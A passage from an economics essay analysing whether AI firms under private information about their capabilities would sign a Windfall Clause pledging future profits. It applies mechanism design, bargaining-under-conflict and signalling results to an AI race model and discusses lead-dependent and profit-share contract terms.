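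Such a payment could still be worthwhile for the public, which would suffer in a disaster but takes no part in the negotiations. The payment would also shrink in proportion to the probability of a windfall. For a 1% chance of a $1 trillion windfall, it would be $1.75 billion per firm (own calculation). Most of the money would be wasted, though, because a flat payment gives the same amount to firms that would have signed for nothing.

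### Which assumptions drive the result

Each additional firm adds danger, which gives even the strongest firm more reason to sign, as it does with an early clause. The table shows the highest donation enmity at which every firm accepts a full pledge (own calculation).

| Number of firms | If each knows its own capability | If none knows any capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
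| 4 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.67 |

With four firms, everyone could sign at a donation enmity of 0.3, and the collapse in the two-firm example would not occur. Private knowledge still lowers the limit by about 0.3 in every row. The improvement also depends on fierce competition. If enmity is 0.25 instead of 0.5, the four-firm limit falls to 0.17.

The exact cancellation of τ is specific to two firms with evenly spread capabilities. With three firms, a smaller pledge lowers participation, the opposite of what a negotiator would hope for. At a donation enmity of 0.3, a full pledge attracts firms up to a capability of 1.48, and a very small pledge only up to 1.30 (own calculation).

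How precisely firms know their own capability also matters. Suppose a firm knows only whether it is in the upper or the lower half of the range. A firm in the upper half then expects 0.698 from the race if everyone else signs, so it would accept a donation enmity of up to 0.30, and the full pledge in the example would just about remain acceptable. A firm's knowledge that it is far ahead does much more damage than a vague sense that it is above average. The METR team's wide range of estimates for Anthropic's research speed is somewhat reassuring, although we can't tell from it how sure the company is of its lead.

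In the example, the firms' capabilities are also independent, so a strong firm has no reason to expect a strong rival. Real firms use similar chips and methods and hire from one another, so a firm that has made a breakthrough might reasonably suspect that others are close to making it too. This would make the race look more dangerous to strong firms and lead more of them to accept the clause.

Two further assumptions are that the firms vote only once and that they coordinate on the more favourable outcome. The firms at 1.5 and 1.6 would both want to vote again as soon as their capabilities became public. If they could, they would be in the late public case, where a fitted clause works well. The single vote therefore represents a situation in which capabilities never become public, or become public too late to negotiate. The coordination assumption matters because a lone signature has no effect,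 so it is always an equilibrium for every firm to refuse. The 17% figure is therefore the better of two possible results.

### Why a cleverer procedure would not bring everyone in

A yes-or-no vote is a crude way to negotiate. The firms could instead exchange offers, bid for exemptions, or each talk to a mediator in private. Analysing all such procedures one by one would be impossible, but a result called the *revelation principle* makes it unnecessary.

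A machine can reproduce any equilibrium of any negotiation. Each firm confidentially reports its type, and the machine works out what that type would have done in the negotiation, does it on the firm's behalf and applies the outcome. If a firm could gain by lying to the machine, it could also have gained in the original negotiation by behaving as another type would, so the original behaviour would not have been an equilibrium. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) make this argument in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*. It follows that if no machine can produce an outcome without giving firms a reason to lie, no other procedure can produce it either.

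In the vote between two firms, each firm reports its capability to the machine, which signs on behalf of any firm that reports 0.83 or less. Honest reporting is optimal because the machine then casts the vote the firm would have chosen.

The principle gives a short proof that no negotiation can guarantee that both firms accept the full pledge whatever their capabilities, even if they can make side payments to each other, in any amounts, based on what they report. If both firms are certain to end up under the pledge, a firm's true capability no longer affects what the agreement is worth to it. It gets 0.7 plus or minus the side payment, so every type would pick the report that brings the best payment. Honesty is therefore optimal only if all types of the same firm expect the same total. That total must be at least 0.875, because the strongest type could get that much from the race. The two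 firms together would need 1.75, but the agreement gives them only 1.4.

The participation constraint is harder to meet for stronger firms, because the agreement is worth the same to every firm but staying out is worth more to stronger ones. Each firm's strength is private information, so if a designer offers more to strong firms alone, weak firms will claim to be strong. The designer can satisfy the strongest firms only by offering every firm as much as the strongest require, and there isn't enough to do that.

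The proof covers payments that depend on what firms report, but not payments that depend on what everyone observes afterwards, such as actual capabilities or profits.

### Bargaining in the shadow of conflict

Economists and political scientists have studied the same structure in disputes that end in court or in war. In *Conflict and the Social Contract*, Bester and Wärneryd (2006) consider two parties dividing something worth 1. If they fail to agree, they fight, and the winner gets only a fraction θ of it. Each party privately knows its own strength, and a stronger party is more likely to win. Fighting destroys part of the value, so two parties who knew each other's strength would always settle.

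When each party's strength is private information, the parties may be unable to agree on how to divide the prize. Bester and Wärneryd prove that an agreement every type accepts exists if and only if the expected payoffs from fighting of each party's strongest type add up to no more than 1, the value of the whole prize. Each of these strongest types expects to meet an average opponent, so their expected payoffs can add up to more than there is to divide. This happens when θ, the share of the prize that survives a fight, exceeds a threshold that always lies between one half and 1. Every possible agreement then leaves some chance of a fight. If a fight destroys more than half of the prize, an equal split always works.

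The two-firm clause fails the same test, because 0.875 + 0.875 is more than 0.7 + 0.7. Racing leaves the two firms an average of 1.16 between them, about a sixth less than the full pledge would (own calculation), but that loss is too small for the clause to pass.

Unlike a settlement in the conflict model, the clause does not always leave the firms with more in total when donation enmity is 0.3. If the leader is far enough ahead to be safe anyway, the two firms get a combined 1.5 from the race but only 1.4 under the clause. Including races where the leader is almost safe, the firms would jointly be better off without the clause in 59% of races (own calculation). A sceptic could therefore argue that strong firms refuse because the clause is often a bad deal, and that private information has little to do with it.

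The case of 0.2 answers this objection, because the clause then gives the firms 1.6 in total and the race never gives them more than 1.5. Some division of the gains would therefore make both firms better off in every race. But the strongest types still want 0.875 each, or 1.75 together, which is more than the 1.6 available. A vote on the full pledge brings in only 63% of firms and covers only 39% of races. Private information alone is the obstacle here, as in Bester and Wärneryd's model.

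Several of their other results carry over to AI firms. If an agreement that everyone accepts exists at all, then a fixed division that ignores what the parties report will do. Elaborate terms based on firms' own claims therefore cannot rescue universal acceptance where a simple division fails. (They can still lower the chance of conflict when universal acceptance is out of reach.)

Agreement is harder when the parties are likely to be weak, because a strong party that expects a weak opponent has little to fear from a fight. This suggests that a Windfall Clause would be harder to agree on among one suspected leader and many laggards than among strong competitors, even though the laggards would be happy to sign.

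Bester and Wärneryd also find that more uncertainty about strength makes universal agreement harder, provided that extra strength brings diminishing returns. Better information about rivals would then help firms agree, but it may make things worse if the negotiation fails. In the race model's two-firm example, disaster risk is higher when capabilities are public than when each firm knows only its own.

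The probability of conflict can rise quickly once fights destroy too little of the prize for universal agreement to be possible. In Bester and Wärneryd's example with four equally likely levels of strength, universal agreement is possible if a fight destroys at least 29% of the prize. The table shows how much conflict remains under the best possible agreement when fights destroy less than that.

| Share of the prize a fight destroys | Lowest achievable probability of a fight |
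|---|---|
| 27% | 11% |
| 25% | 21% |
| 20% | 41% |
| 15% | 53% |
| 10% | 83% |

### Secret strength and secret costs

Whether a secret blocks agreement depends on what the secret is about. Fey and Ramsay's *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* compares two kinds of secret in disputes between countries. In one, everybody knows each side's chance of winning a war, but only the side itself knows its cost of fighting. An arbitrator can then always propose dividing the territory in proportion to those chances. A country with a 60% chance of winning gets 60% of the territory. War would give it 60% on average, minus its costs, so it accepts the division no matter how high or low those costs are.

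In the other kind, the costs are known and each side's military strength is secret. No such division is available, because the chance of winning is in dispute. Fey and Ramsay add together the shares of the prize that each side's strongest type would expect to win by fighting. They prove that if this sum exceeds the whole prize by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, no bargaining procedure in which both sides are free to refuse can rule out war. Otherwise, some procedure can always keep the peace.

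A firm's private information about its capabilities affects its rivals' prospects as well as its own. A windfall clause would have a much better chance if AI firms knew roughly where each of them stood and hid only how much they feared a reckless race. Some of what they hide probably is of this kind, such as how worried their leaders are about safety. But what they withhold about research speed and unreleased models bears directly on who would win the race.

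According to Fey and Ramsay, if greater strength always improves the odds of winning, the weakest types never fight, those in between sometimes fight, and the strongest always fight, though any of these groups may be empty. The vote between two firms has only the last two groups. Firms with capability above 0.83 always race without a clause, while firms below that level do so only when they meet a rival that refuses, which happens 58% of the time.

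In their paper, the smallest outside subsidy that would guarantee peace equals the sum of what the strongest types expect to get from fighting, minus the total value available under an agreement. For the clause, this is 1.75 − 1.4 = 0.35, or 0.175 for each firm, the same flat payment as before. Fey and Ramsay note that the subsidy can approach the value of the whole prize when the losses from war are small.

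### A comparison with buying and selling

The best-known result of this kind is Myerson and Satterthwaite's, which concerns a sale between one seller and one potential buyer. Each privately knows what the object is worth to them, and either can walk away. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that if the two ranges of possible values overlap, no procedure can ensure that the sale happens exactly when the buyer values the object more, unless an outsider subsidizes it. The seller has a reason to overstate the object's value and the buyer has a reason to understate it, and the payments needed to keep both honest exceed what the sale is worth.

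If the buyer's and seller's values are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best possible procedure completes a sale only when the buyer's value is at least 0.25 higher than the seller's. Sales then take place in 28% of cases, although they would be worthwhile in 50% (own calculation). Full efficiency requires a subsidy of one sixth, which equals the average gain from trade. The subsidy for the clause is worse value still, because it is 0.35 and the total gain is only 0.244.

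The two problems have different sources, however. A buyer and a seller can fail to agree because they do not know whether a sale is worthwhile. If the buyer's value were certain to be higher, they could always trade at a single price between their two ranges of values. In a conflict, both sides can know that an agreement would make them better off in total and still fail to reach one, because what each side gets without one depends on the other's private information. At a donation enmity of 0.2 the clause has only the conflict problem, and at 0.3 it has both.

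Both impossibility results depend on assumptions about the parties' preferences. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) drops Myerson and Satterthwaite's assumption that an extra dollar is worth the same to a trader however rich they are. It shows that efficient trade becomes possible if what people want does not depend too strongly on their private information. The conflict models and the race model likewise assume that the parties do not mind risk. A firm whose directors would pay to avoid a gamble on its future would accept less than 0.875 in exchange for certainty, which would narrow the gap between what strong firms want and what the clause offers.

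### The best that an organiser could do

If universal agreement is impossible, an organiser can still try to make conflict as rare as possible. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) shows how in a model with only two types, strong and weak. The solution depends on two conditions. Strong parties must be willing to take part, and weak ones must have no reason to pose as strong. The second condition makes some conflict unavoidable, because a weak party will admit its weakness only if claiming strength is risky. The organiser must therefore sometimes let two parties that both claim to be strong fight.

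Suppose a fight destroys a fifth of the prize, a strong party beats a weak one 80% of the time, and half of all parties are strong. A strong party then expects 52% of the prize from fighting, slightly more than the 50% it would get from an equal split. Under the best arrangement, a strong party gets about 60% of the prize when it faces a weak one, and parties of equal strength split it evenly. But when both claim to be strong, the organiser walks away 57% of the time and they fight. Because of that 2-point shortfall, 14% of all disputes end in a fight (own calculation from the formulas of Hörner and colleagues).

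For AI firms, this means that an organiser would have to be ready to abandon the clause when two firms both report high capability. In the race model, closely matched firms like these produce most of the danger that remains after the vote. The analogy is loose, because Hörner and colleagues treat all fights as equally bad and an organiser concerned with AI safety would not. Such an organiser would try to shift the risk of failure to pairs of firms that are far apart in capability, but in those pairs the leader has the least reason to accept any clause.

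Hörner and colleagues' more encouraging main finding is that a mediator who can only recommend a settlement prevents as many fights as an arbitrator who can impose one. The mediator does this by controlling what the parties learn. It sometimes proposes an equal split even when one side is strong and the other weak. The strong side accepts because it cannot be sure that its opponent is weak. In this model, then, a court's power to impose a settlement does not help overcome the problem of private information.

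The result holds only under demanding conditions. The mediator must talk to each side privately, keep what it hears secret, and be able to commit to walking away when its rules require it, even if a deal is still possible. The parties must also have no other way to learn about each other. An AI firm might infer something from being offered unusually generous terms, or from having just seen its rival turn the clause down.

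Zheng (2019), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for peace*, studies conflicts in which every contestant spends effort it cannot recover, win or lose, and chooses how hard to fight after a peace proposal fails. The value of refusing therefore depends on how the others respond, rather than being fixed. Zheng distinguishes peace that holds only if everyone shares the same expectation about what follows a veto from peace that holds whatever a party expects. This issue did not arise in the vote between two AI firms because capabilities became public before the race. If capabilities stay private, a refusal can change how the rival races.

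## What a signature or a refusal reveals

If a firm's capabilities stay private, investors, staff and rivals will draw conclusions from whether it signs, and the firm will take those conclusions into account when it decides.

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives the standard account of such inferences. An employer cannot see how productive an applicant is, but can see other characteristics. Spence calls those an applicant cannot change, such as age, *indices*, and those an applicant can change with money or effort, such as education, *signals*. A signal can separate able applicants from the rest only if able applicants need less money or effort to acquire it, since otherwise the rest would have at least as much reason to acquire it.

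In Spence's example, half the applicants might produce 1 and the other half 2. A unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group 0.5, and it makes nobody more productive. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant would net only 0.5 by studying, so they get no education and earn 1. A more productive applicant nets 1.25 by studying, so they get 1.5 units. Employers see that the educated applicants are the more productive ones, as they believed, so they keep paying the same wages. Both groups are worse off than they would be without signalling, because employers would then pay everyone the average of 1.5.

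### A pledge costs the weak firm less

A pledge of future profits has the opposite cost pattern. Consider two firms that look alike from outside, either of which would earn 100 from a windfall. The strong firm privately puts its chance of one at 0.6 and the weak firm at 0.2. A pledge of 10% then has an expected cost of 6 for the strong firm and 2 for the weak one. If signing brings goodwill worth 4 to either of them, the weak firm gains 2 by signing and the strong firm loses 2, so only the weak firm signs. (Each pledge here binds on its own, and neither firm places any value on the donated money.)

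The strong firm can therefore prove its strength by refusing to sign, but not by signing. Refusing leaves the strong firm better off by 2 on balance and the weak firm worse off by 2, which satisfies Spence's condition.

A reputation for strength may benefit a firm, perhaps by attracting capital or staff. If it is worth more than 2, the weak firm would rather refuse and pass for strong, so outsiders will stop treating every refusal as proof of strength. Suppose outsiders initially think each firm is equally likely to be strong or weak, and judge each one separately. If being seen as certainly strong is worth 3 more than being seen as certainly weak, the weak firm signs half the time. Once the difference reaches 4, there is an equilibrium in which nobody signs, because a firm that refuses keeps an average reputation, while one that signs is taken to be weak and loses at least 2 (own calculation).

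That equilibrium holds only if outsiders would believe a firm that signed anyway was probably weak. Since nobody signs, they never see evidence that could test this belief. Spence found the same thing in his model of the job market, where employers can hold beliefs that discourage everyone from studying and so never see a case that might correct them.

The untested belief that a surprise signature comes from the weak firm is still reasonable. Suppose a reputation for strength is worth 5. The weak firm would gain from a surprise signature if outsiders then gave it more than a 10% chance of being strong, while the strong firm would need them to give it more than 90%. The weak firm is therefore much more likely to sign. At the same value, there is also an equilibrium in which both firms sign, but it requires outsiders to believe that a surprise refusal comes from the weak firm. That belief is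 unreasonable by the same standard, because the strong firm has far more reason to refuse (own calculation).

O'Keefe and colleagues hoped that a signature would show good intentions. It might, because donating costs a firm less if it values the causes. But a firm may also sign because it is weak and expects to owe little. A strong firm that values a donated dollar at 70 cents has an expected cost of 1.8, almost the same as the 2 that a weak and entirely selfish firm expects (own calculation). An outsider who sees either firm sign learns that it expected the pledge to cost little, but can't easily tell which reason applies.

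A refusal also reveals something only if the firm received a real offer. Most firms that have not signed a Windfall Clause have never had to decide whether to.

### How investors would read a pledge

Research on how companies raise money suggests that investors do make this kind of inference. *Informational Asymmetries, Financial Structure, and Financial Intermediation* (Leland and Pyle, 1977) models an entrepreneur who knows how good a project is and investors who do not. Keeping a large stake ties up the entrepreneur's wealth in one risky venture, and an entrepreneur with a good project is more willing to accept that risk. Investors therefore value a firm more highly when the entrepreneur keeps more of it. In the version of the model that Leland and Pyle solve completely, an entrepreneur who keeps 90% signals an expected return about seven times as far above the break-even level as one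 who keeps half (own calculation). The need to signal leads entrepreneurs to keep more of their firms than they would if they could prove the quality of their projects directly.

Pledging part of the upside is like a company selling new shares when its managers know more than the buyers. It is less like a founder giving up part of their own stake, because a pledge takes the same fraction from every shareholder and leaves the founder's share of what remains unchanged.

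Myers and Majluf (1984), in *Corporate Financing and Investment Decisions*, consider a company whose existing assets are worth either 150 or 50, with equal probability. Only its managers know which. It must sell new shares worth 100 to pay for a project that would add 20 to its value in the good case and 10 in the bad one. If it sold shares in both cases, buyers would value the old shares at 115, the average of 170 and 60. In the good case the old shareholders would then end up with 144, less than the 150 they already have. So the company sells shares only in the bad case. Buyers work this out, so when a company sells shares, they value its old shares at only 60. The company with good assets gives up a worthwhile project because funding it would mean selling part of itself too cheaply.

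A strong AI firm that signs a Windfall Clause also gives up part of its future profits for too little goodwill. Myers and Majluf note that share prices fall, on average, when companies announce a new issue. In a variant of their example, the project adds 100 in the good case instead of 20, so the company sells shares in both cases and investors learn nothing from the sale. Similarly, enough goodwill would lead both AI firms to sign. If a reputation for strength is worth 4, goodwill of 8, twice the amount in the original example, would be enough even if outsiders took every refusal as proof of strength (own calculation).

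A strong firm cannot solve this problem just by saying that it is strong. According to Myers and Majluf, a company cannot persuade investors by announcing "We have great prospects, but we can't tell you the details", because every company would like to make that announcement. To be believed, a company would have to give details that investors could check, and those details would usually inform its competitors too.

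A more direct problem, which O'Keefe and colleagues took seriously in 2020, is that signing could deter investors. A firm bound by the clause can't offer as high a return on new capital as an unbound competitor, so money might flow to the firms that refused. If the more public-spirited firms are the ones that sign, they would become less likely to win.

They replied that a firm could pay what it owes in shares rather than cash, and could issue new preferred shares whose holders would have a better claim on windfall profits than the donation recipients. This does not help much. A company that owes $1 billion in cash can raise it by selling $1 billion of shares, and one that owes shares can use cash to buy back the same number, so the form of payment hardly affects what investors get. A better claim matters mainly in bankruptcy, and a bankrupt firm owes nothing under the clause.

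Exempting new shares altogether would protect new investors, but it would also let the firm dilute its promise. If a company with 80 shares pledged half its windfall and then issued 10 exempt shares, the effective pledge would fall to 44.4%. A young company that raised money many times could reduce it to almost nothing. A later proposal would issue a special class of low-ranking shares at signing and hold them in trust. This might make the obligation simpler to administer, but investors would still expect less.

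What investors infer from a signature could deter firms much more than the payments. If only weak firms sign, investors value a signatory's windfall at 18 and a refuser's at 60. The pledge itself accounts for only 2 of the 42 difference, and the rest comes from what the signature reveals. A weak firm about to sell more than 5% of its shares would gain more from a strong firm's share price than from signing. If it were about to sell 10% or more, the equilibrium in which no firm signs would be possible (own calculation). The all-or-nothing rule would remove the disadvantage of being the only firm bound, but investors could still see how each firm voted.

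These figures are based on the assumption that investors know nothing else about the firm. In practice they also see its products and revenue, and the more they learn from those, the less they need to infer from a signature.

### When a pledge would show confidence

Signing could also look like a boast, since a firm that bothers to pledge part of a trillion-dollar profit presumably thinks it might earn one.

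With fixed goodwill, a signature cannot be evidence of strength. The weak firm already gains 2 by signing. If signing also made outsiders think it was strong, it would gain even more, so it would certainly sign.

A signature can indicate a strong firm if signing benefits the strong firm more than the weak one, and this difference exceeds the difference in their costs. One benefit O'Keefe and colleagues list, a lower risk of hostile regulation or seizure, could meet this condition because it matters most to a firm with a windfall to protect. Suppose signing brings no goodwill now but would save the winner 15 that a government would otherwise take. After the pledged 10 is subtracted, the winner gains 5, and the chance of that gain is worth 3 today to the strong firm and 1 to the weak one. If signing also has a fixed cost of 2, for lawyers and changes to the company's charter, only the strong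 firm signs (own calculation).

This works only while a reputation for strength is worth no more than 1. Otherwise the weak firm will pay the fixed cost too, though a higher fixed cost would keep it out. The fixed cost is the part of the arrangement that proves a firm's confidence, as education does in Spence's example, and the pledge of profits weakens that proof.

So it is more natural to infer confidence from a refusal. Celik and Peters (2011), in *Equilibrium Rejection of a Mechanism*, mention a similar case from banking and industry, where a firm that turns down a government bailout signals that it expects its assets to perform well without help.

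### What a refusal teaches rivals

Rivals also learn from a refusal, which affects how they compete afterwards. Cramton and Palfrey (1990) study this problem in *Ratifiable Mechanisms*. In their model, an outsider with no private information proposes an agreement, and the parties vote on it at the same time. If anyone votes no, they go back to competing, now using what they inferred from the vote. A firm's payoff from refusing therefore depends on what the others infer from its refusal.

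The main example is a cartel of two firms. Each firm's production cost is between 0 and 1, and only that firm knows it. Under the cartel, the firm with the lower cost supplies the whole market and the two share the revenue. Suppose first that nobody learns anything from a refusal. Then a firm votes for the cartel whatever its cost. Even a firm with a cost of 0.22, which has the least to gain, expects a profit of 0.0999 from the cartel and 0.093 from competition.

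But when a firm unexpectedly refuses, its rival ought to ask which types could gain by refusing. Cramton and Palfrey define a *credible veto set* as a group of types that would gain by refusing, and the only types that would, if the rival believed the refuser belonged to the group. In the cartel, it consists of all firms with costs below 0.444. A rival that infers low costs expects the refuser to produce a lot, so it cuts its own output, which raises the refuser's profit. Efficient firms now prefer to refuse, and the agreement collapses even though every type would otherwise have accepted it.

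The effect can also go the other way. Cramton and Palfrey consider a rule that sets a minimum output for any firm that produces at all. Inefficient firms would rather produce less than the minimum, so they would lose a little from the rule and would veto it if a veto revealed nothing about them. But a veto would reveal that the firm was inefficient, and its rival would respond by producing more. The firm would then do worse by vetoing than by accepting, so everyone accepts the rule.

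Cramton and Palfrey's conclusion about the cartel depends on how strictly one limits what rivals may believe about a firm that refuses. A weak test requires only that the refuser be of a type that could gain from refusing under some belief. The rival can then assume that the refuser's cost is 0.562, the highest cost that passes, and the cartel survives. The cartel fails two stricter tests, and it also fails Cramton and Palfrey's own test, the credible veto set. Their test has the advantage that the types rivals suspect of refusing are the same types that gain from it.

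### How beliefs change the race

An AI firm that seems strong may benefit in the same way as an efficient producer in the cartel example. In the race model, a rival has no reason to overtake a leader whose advantage is at least as large as enmity, which was 0.5 in the earlier example. Suppose the rival's capability is 1 and a refusal convinces it that the refuser's is 1.5. If the rival gives up on winning and takes full precautions, a refuser whose true capability is only 1.2 can also take full precautions and still win. If the rival had known the true gap was 0.2, the refuser would have had to cut its safety to 40% (own calculation).

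A refusal can also make the race more dangerous, particularly when both firms refuse. In the two-firm example, if each firm knows only its own capability x, its safety is x/1.5, up to a maximum of 1. If both refuse and each concludes that the other's capability is above some cut-off h, safety falls to (x − h)/1.5. This is because only differences in capability affect who wins, so the same formula applies with h subtracted from both capabilities.

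With the cut-off of 0.83 from the earlier vote, a firm with a capability of 1.5 lowers its safety from 100% to 44% because it now knows that its rival is not weak. In races between two refusers, the risk of disaster is 48%, compared with about 5% if the firms had ignored each other's votes (own calculation). A failed negotiation could therefore leave the public worse off than if nobody had proposed a clause.

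A weak firm has reason to avoid looking strong to its rivals. Suppose its capability is 0.8 and the leader's is 1.5. If the leader knows this, it takes every precaution and the weak firm's payoff is 0.5. If a refusal persuades the leader that the weak firm is at 1.4, the leader cuts its safety to 20%, and the weak firm's payoff falls to 0.1 (own calculation). A weak firm would therefore like its investors to think it strong and its closest competitor to think it weak, but both see the same vote.

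A strong firm may also want to look weak, which undermines the earlier result that strong firms refuse. That result assumed that a firm's vote makes no difference if its rival refuses. But if capabilities stay private, the vote still affects what the rival believes. For example, suppose a firm with capability 1.6 faces one with capability 1.5, and both expect only firms below 0.83 to sign. If both refuse, the stronger firm wins with a safety of only 51%. If the stronger firm signs and its rival refuses, the clause fails, but the rival believes itself far ahead and takes full precautions. The stronger firm can then take full precautions too and still win.

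With a full pledge and donation enmity at 0.3, the firm at 1.6 would expect 0.78 from signing and 0.68 from refusing, averaged over all the rivals it might face (own calculation). An equilibrium in which weak firms sign and strong firms refuse therefore cannot exist at that cut-off. Some strong firms would sign in the hope that their rivals refused, rivals would learn to distrust signatures, and the calculation would change again. Bova and colleagues left the case out because of this difficulty. For the same reason, the participation figures from the earlier vote are not a forecast for firms that keep their capabilities secret throughout.

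### Agreements that work because some firms refuse

Celik and Peters show that a refusal, which an organiser would normally see as a failure, can be part of the design. Some outcomes are possible only if certain types of participant turn the agreement down.

In their example, firm 1 has a known production cost of 0.7. Firm 2's cost is either 0.65 or 1, with equal probability, and only firm 2 knows which. If the two compete while firm 1 remains ignorant, firm 1 expects a profit of 0.014745. It would therefore reject any agreement that gave it less if both types of firm 2 were sure to accept. The organiser instead proposes terms that suit firm 2 only if its cost is low, so firm 2's answer reveals its cost whether or not the agreement goes ahead. In competition, a low-cost firm 2 would produce more once firm 1 knew its cost. This lowers firm 1's average profit from competition to 0.014722, so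 firm 1 will accept slightly less than before.

The difference is under 0.2%, so the example shows that an organiser could gain but gives little indication of how much. Economists often consider only agreements that every type accepts, and the example weakens the case for this shortcut. It is safe if refusing always leads to the same payoff, but if refusals change how firms compete, an organiser who relies on it may overlook better agreements.

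This suggests that the organiser of a Windfall Clause should plan for what follows a refusal as carefully as for what follows a signature. However, Celik and Peters assume that the organiser cares only about profits and output. In an AI race, a proposal that sorts firms by strength could also show two strong competitors how close they are.

### The firm that proposes the terms

The analysis so far assumes that an outsider writes the clause. A firm that proposes its own terms reveals something about its type before anyone votes, because different types of firm want different terms.

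Suppose a firm can offer either to pledge 10% of a windfall or to donate 4 immediately. The pledge costs the strong firm 6 and the weak firm 2, so the strong firm prefers the donation and the weak firm prefers the pledge. Proposing the pledge therefore suggests that a firm does not expect large profits. If the weak firm wants to hide this, it must offer the donation too, which costs it twice as much as the pledge (own calculation).

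Economists call this the *informed-principal problem*, the principal being the party that sets the terms. *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal* (Myerson, 1983) explains that a principal can conceal what it knows only if it would choose the same terms whatever it knew, but its knowledge may affect which terms it prefers. One solution is for the principal to propose, whatever it knows, the same contract that contains several options. Our hypothetical firm could propose a contract that allows either form of payment, and choose between them only after its rivals had agreed. The firm's later choice would reveal something about what it knows, but its proposal would not.

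How much this hurts the proposer depends on whether its secret directly affects the other party's payoff. *The Principal-Agent Relationship with an Informed Principal* (Maskin and Tirole, 1990) shows that when it does not, the proposer generally does at least as well as if everyone knew the secret. *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal* (Mylovanov and Tröger) shows that if money can also change hands freely and the parties' secrets are independent, the proposer can even obtain the contract it would have chosen before learning its secret.

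A firm's secret about its AI capability does affect its rival, because it determines the rival's chance of winning and how safe the winner will be. Maskin and Tirole (1992), in *The Principal-Agent Relationship with an Informed Principal, II*, analyse this harder case. Their benchmark is the best contract each type of proposer could offer that the other party would accept whatever it believed about the proposer. In every equilibrium, each type does at least as well as under that benchmark. This limits how much a proposer can lose through suspicion, but in an AI race the benchmark may be poor, because the terms would have to be generous enough for a rival to accept even if it thought itself well ahead.

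The race gives a leader a further reason to keep quiet. A leader gains most from a late clause when its advantage is small, and gains nothing when it is far enough ahead to be fully safe. So if a leader suddenly proposes a strong clause, its rivals may conclude that the race is closer than they thought and start cutting precautions before any negotiation begins. A proposal from an outsider who knows none of the firms' secrets would avoid this, which is why Cramton and Palfrey assume one.

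## Contract terms that could bring capable firms in

An outside organiser has no private information to reveal, but it still needs terms that the most capable firms will accept. Those firms refused a fixed pledge in the two-firm vote, and no payments based on firms' own claims could bring every firm in. Terms that depend on facts everyone can observe later might be more successful at bringing firms in.

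### A pledge that shrinks as the lead grows

The size of the lead is one such fact. Bova and colleagues worked out the smallest pledge that makes a leader fully safe once capabilities are public, and it depends on the gap Δ between the two most capable firms. An organiser could write their formula into the contract in place of a fixed number, and ask firms to sign while each still knows only its own capability. Someone then verifies the gap before the race. If Δ is at least e (enmity), the winner owes nothing. Otherwise it owes the share

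τ = (1 − Δ/e)/(1 − e_wc·Δ/e),

where e_wc is donation enmity. The table uses the earlier example, with enmity at 0.5 and donation enmity at 0.3 (own calculation).

| Lead Δ | Pledged share | Leader's payoff without and with the clause | Runner-up's payoff without and with the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 and 0.70 | 0 and 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 85% | 0.20 and 0.74 | 0.10 and 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 59% | 0.50 and 0.82 | 0.25 and 0.62 |
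| 0.4 | 26% | 0.80 and 0.92 | 0.40 and 0.55 |
| 0.5 or more | 0% | 1 and 1 | 0.50 and 0.50 |

Neither firm is worse off in any row, so signing is at least as good as refusing, whatever a firm believes about its rival's strength. Because every type signs, nobody can infer a firm's type from its signature. In this example, the result holds for any donation enmity up to 0.5.

The strongest possible firm expects a payoff of 0.96 under these terms, compared with 0.875 from the race and 0.7 from the fixed full pledge. Disaster risk falls to zero, compared with 14.6% after the vote on the fixed pledge. Good causes get about 25% of all windfalls, compared with 17% when only the weaker firms sign a full pledge (own calculation).

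As a way of sharing wealth, though, the terms look perverse. A firm that leaves everyone else far behind gives away nothing, which is the case that most worried O'Keefe and colleagues. An organiser could add a minimum pledge of one third for every winner. The strongest firm would still expect slightly more from signing than from the race (0.880 against 0.875), and good causes would get about 46% of windfalls (own calculation). But whether a firm should sign would then depend on its beliefs, and a strong firm that thought its rivals unusually weak would refuse.

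The pledge depends on the verified lead, which both firms have reasons to distort. Suppose the leader is 0.25 ahead. If it convinces both the verifier and its rival that it is 0.5 ahead, its pledge disappears and its payoff rises from 0.82 to 1. The rival gives up on overtaking, so the race stays safe and only the good causes lose. But if the rival knows the true gap, removing the pledge makes it eager to overtake again. The leader then has to cut its safety to 50%, and its payoff falls to 0.5. Even claiming a lead of only 0.4 would reduce its payoff to 0.58 in this case (own calculation).

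So an organiser could ask the leader, provided the runner-up already knows the truth. The runner-up's own report is less reliable because it gains when the leader pledges more, so it would like the verifier to think the firms are level. If the verifier believed this, the runner-up's payoff would rise from 0.62 to 0.7, even if the leader knew they were not.

Honest errors by the verifier also matter, and overestimating a lead does more harm than underestimating it. If the verifier estimates a lead of 0.25 as 0.3, the pledge is too small and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 17%. With an estimate of 0.2, the race stays fully safe and the leader loses only about 0.03 (own calculation). The verifier should therefore round leads down, even though some leaders who would have been safe anyway will owe a small amount.

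The formula also assumes that the firms learn the gap before they choose their precautions. If capabilities stay private throughout the race, a pledge based on the gap no longer guarantees full safety.

### Paying with a share of the results

If nobody can measure a firm's lead but everyone can eventually see its profits, a clause can still adjust to the firm's strength by taking a percentage of profits. A strong firm expects to pay more than a weak one under the same percentage. Research on auctions suggests that this adjustment is a large advantage in some circumstances and a serious disadvantage in others.

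Suppose AI firms must sign a windfall clause to get something they cannot do without, such as a licence to operate. Each firm must also invest 10. A strong firm then has a 0.6 chance of a windfall of 100, and a weak firm has a 0.2 chance. Before paying for the licence, the strong firm expects a net gain of 50 and the weak firm 10. The highest cash price both will pay is 10, which leaves the strong firm with 40 and the weak firm with nothing. If the price is instead half of any windfall, the weak firm still expects to break even, but the strong firm expects to keep only 20. The organiser then expects to collect 40 from the two firms instead of 20 (own calculation).

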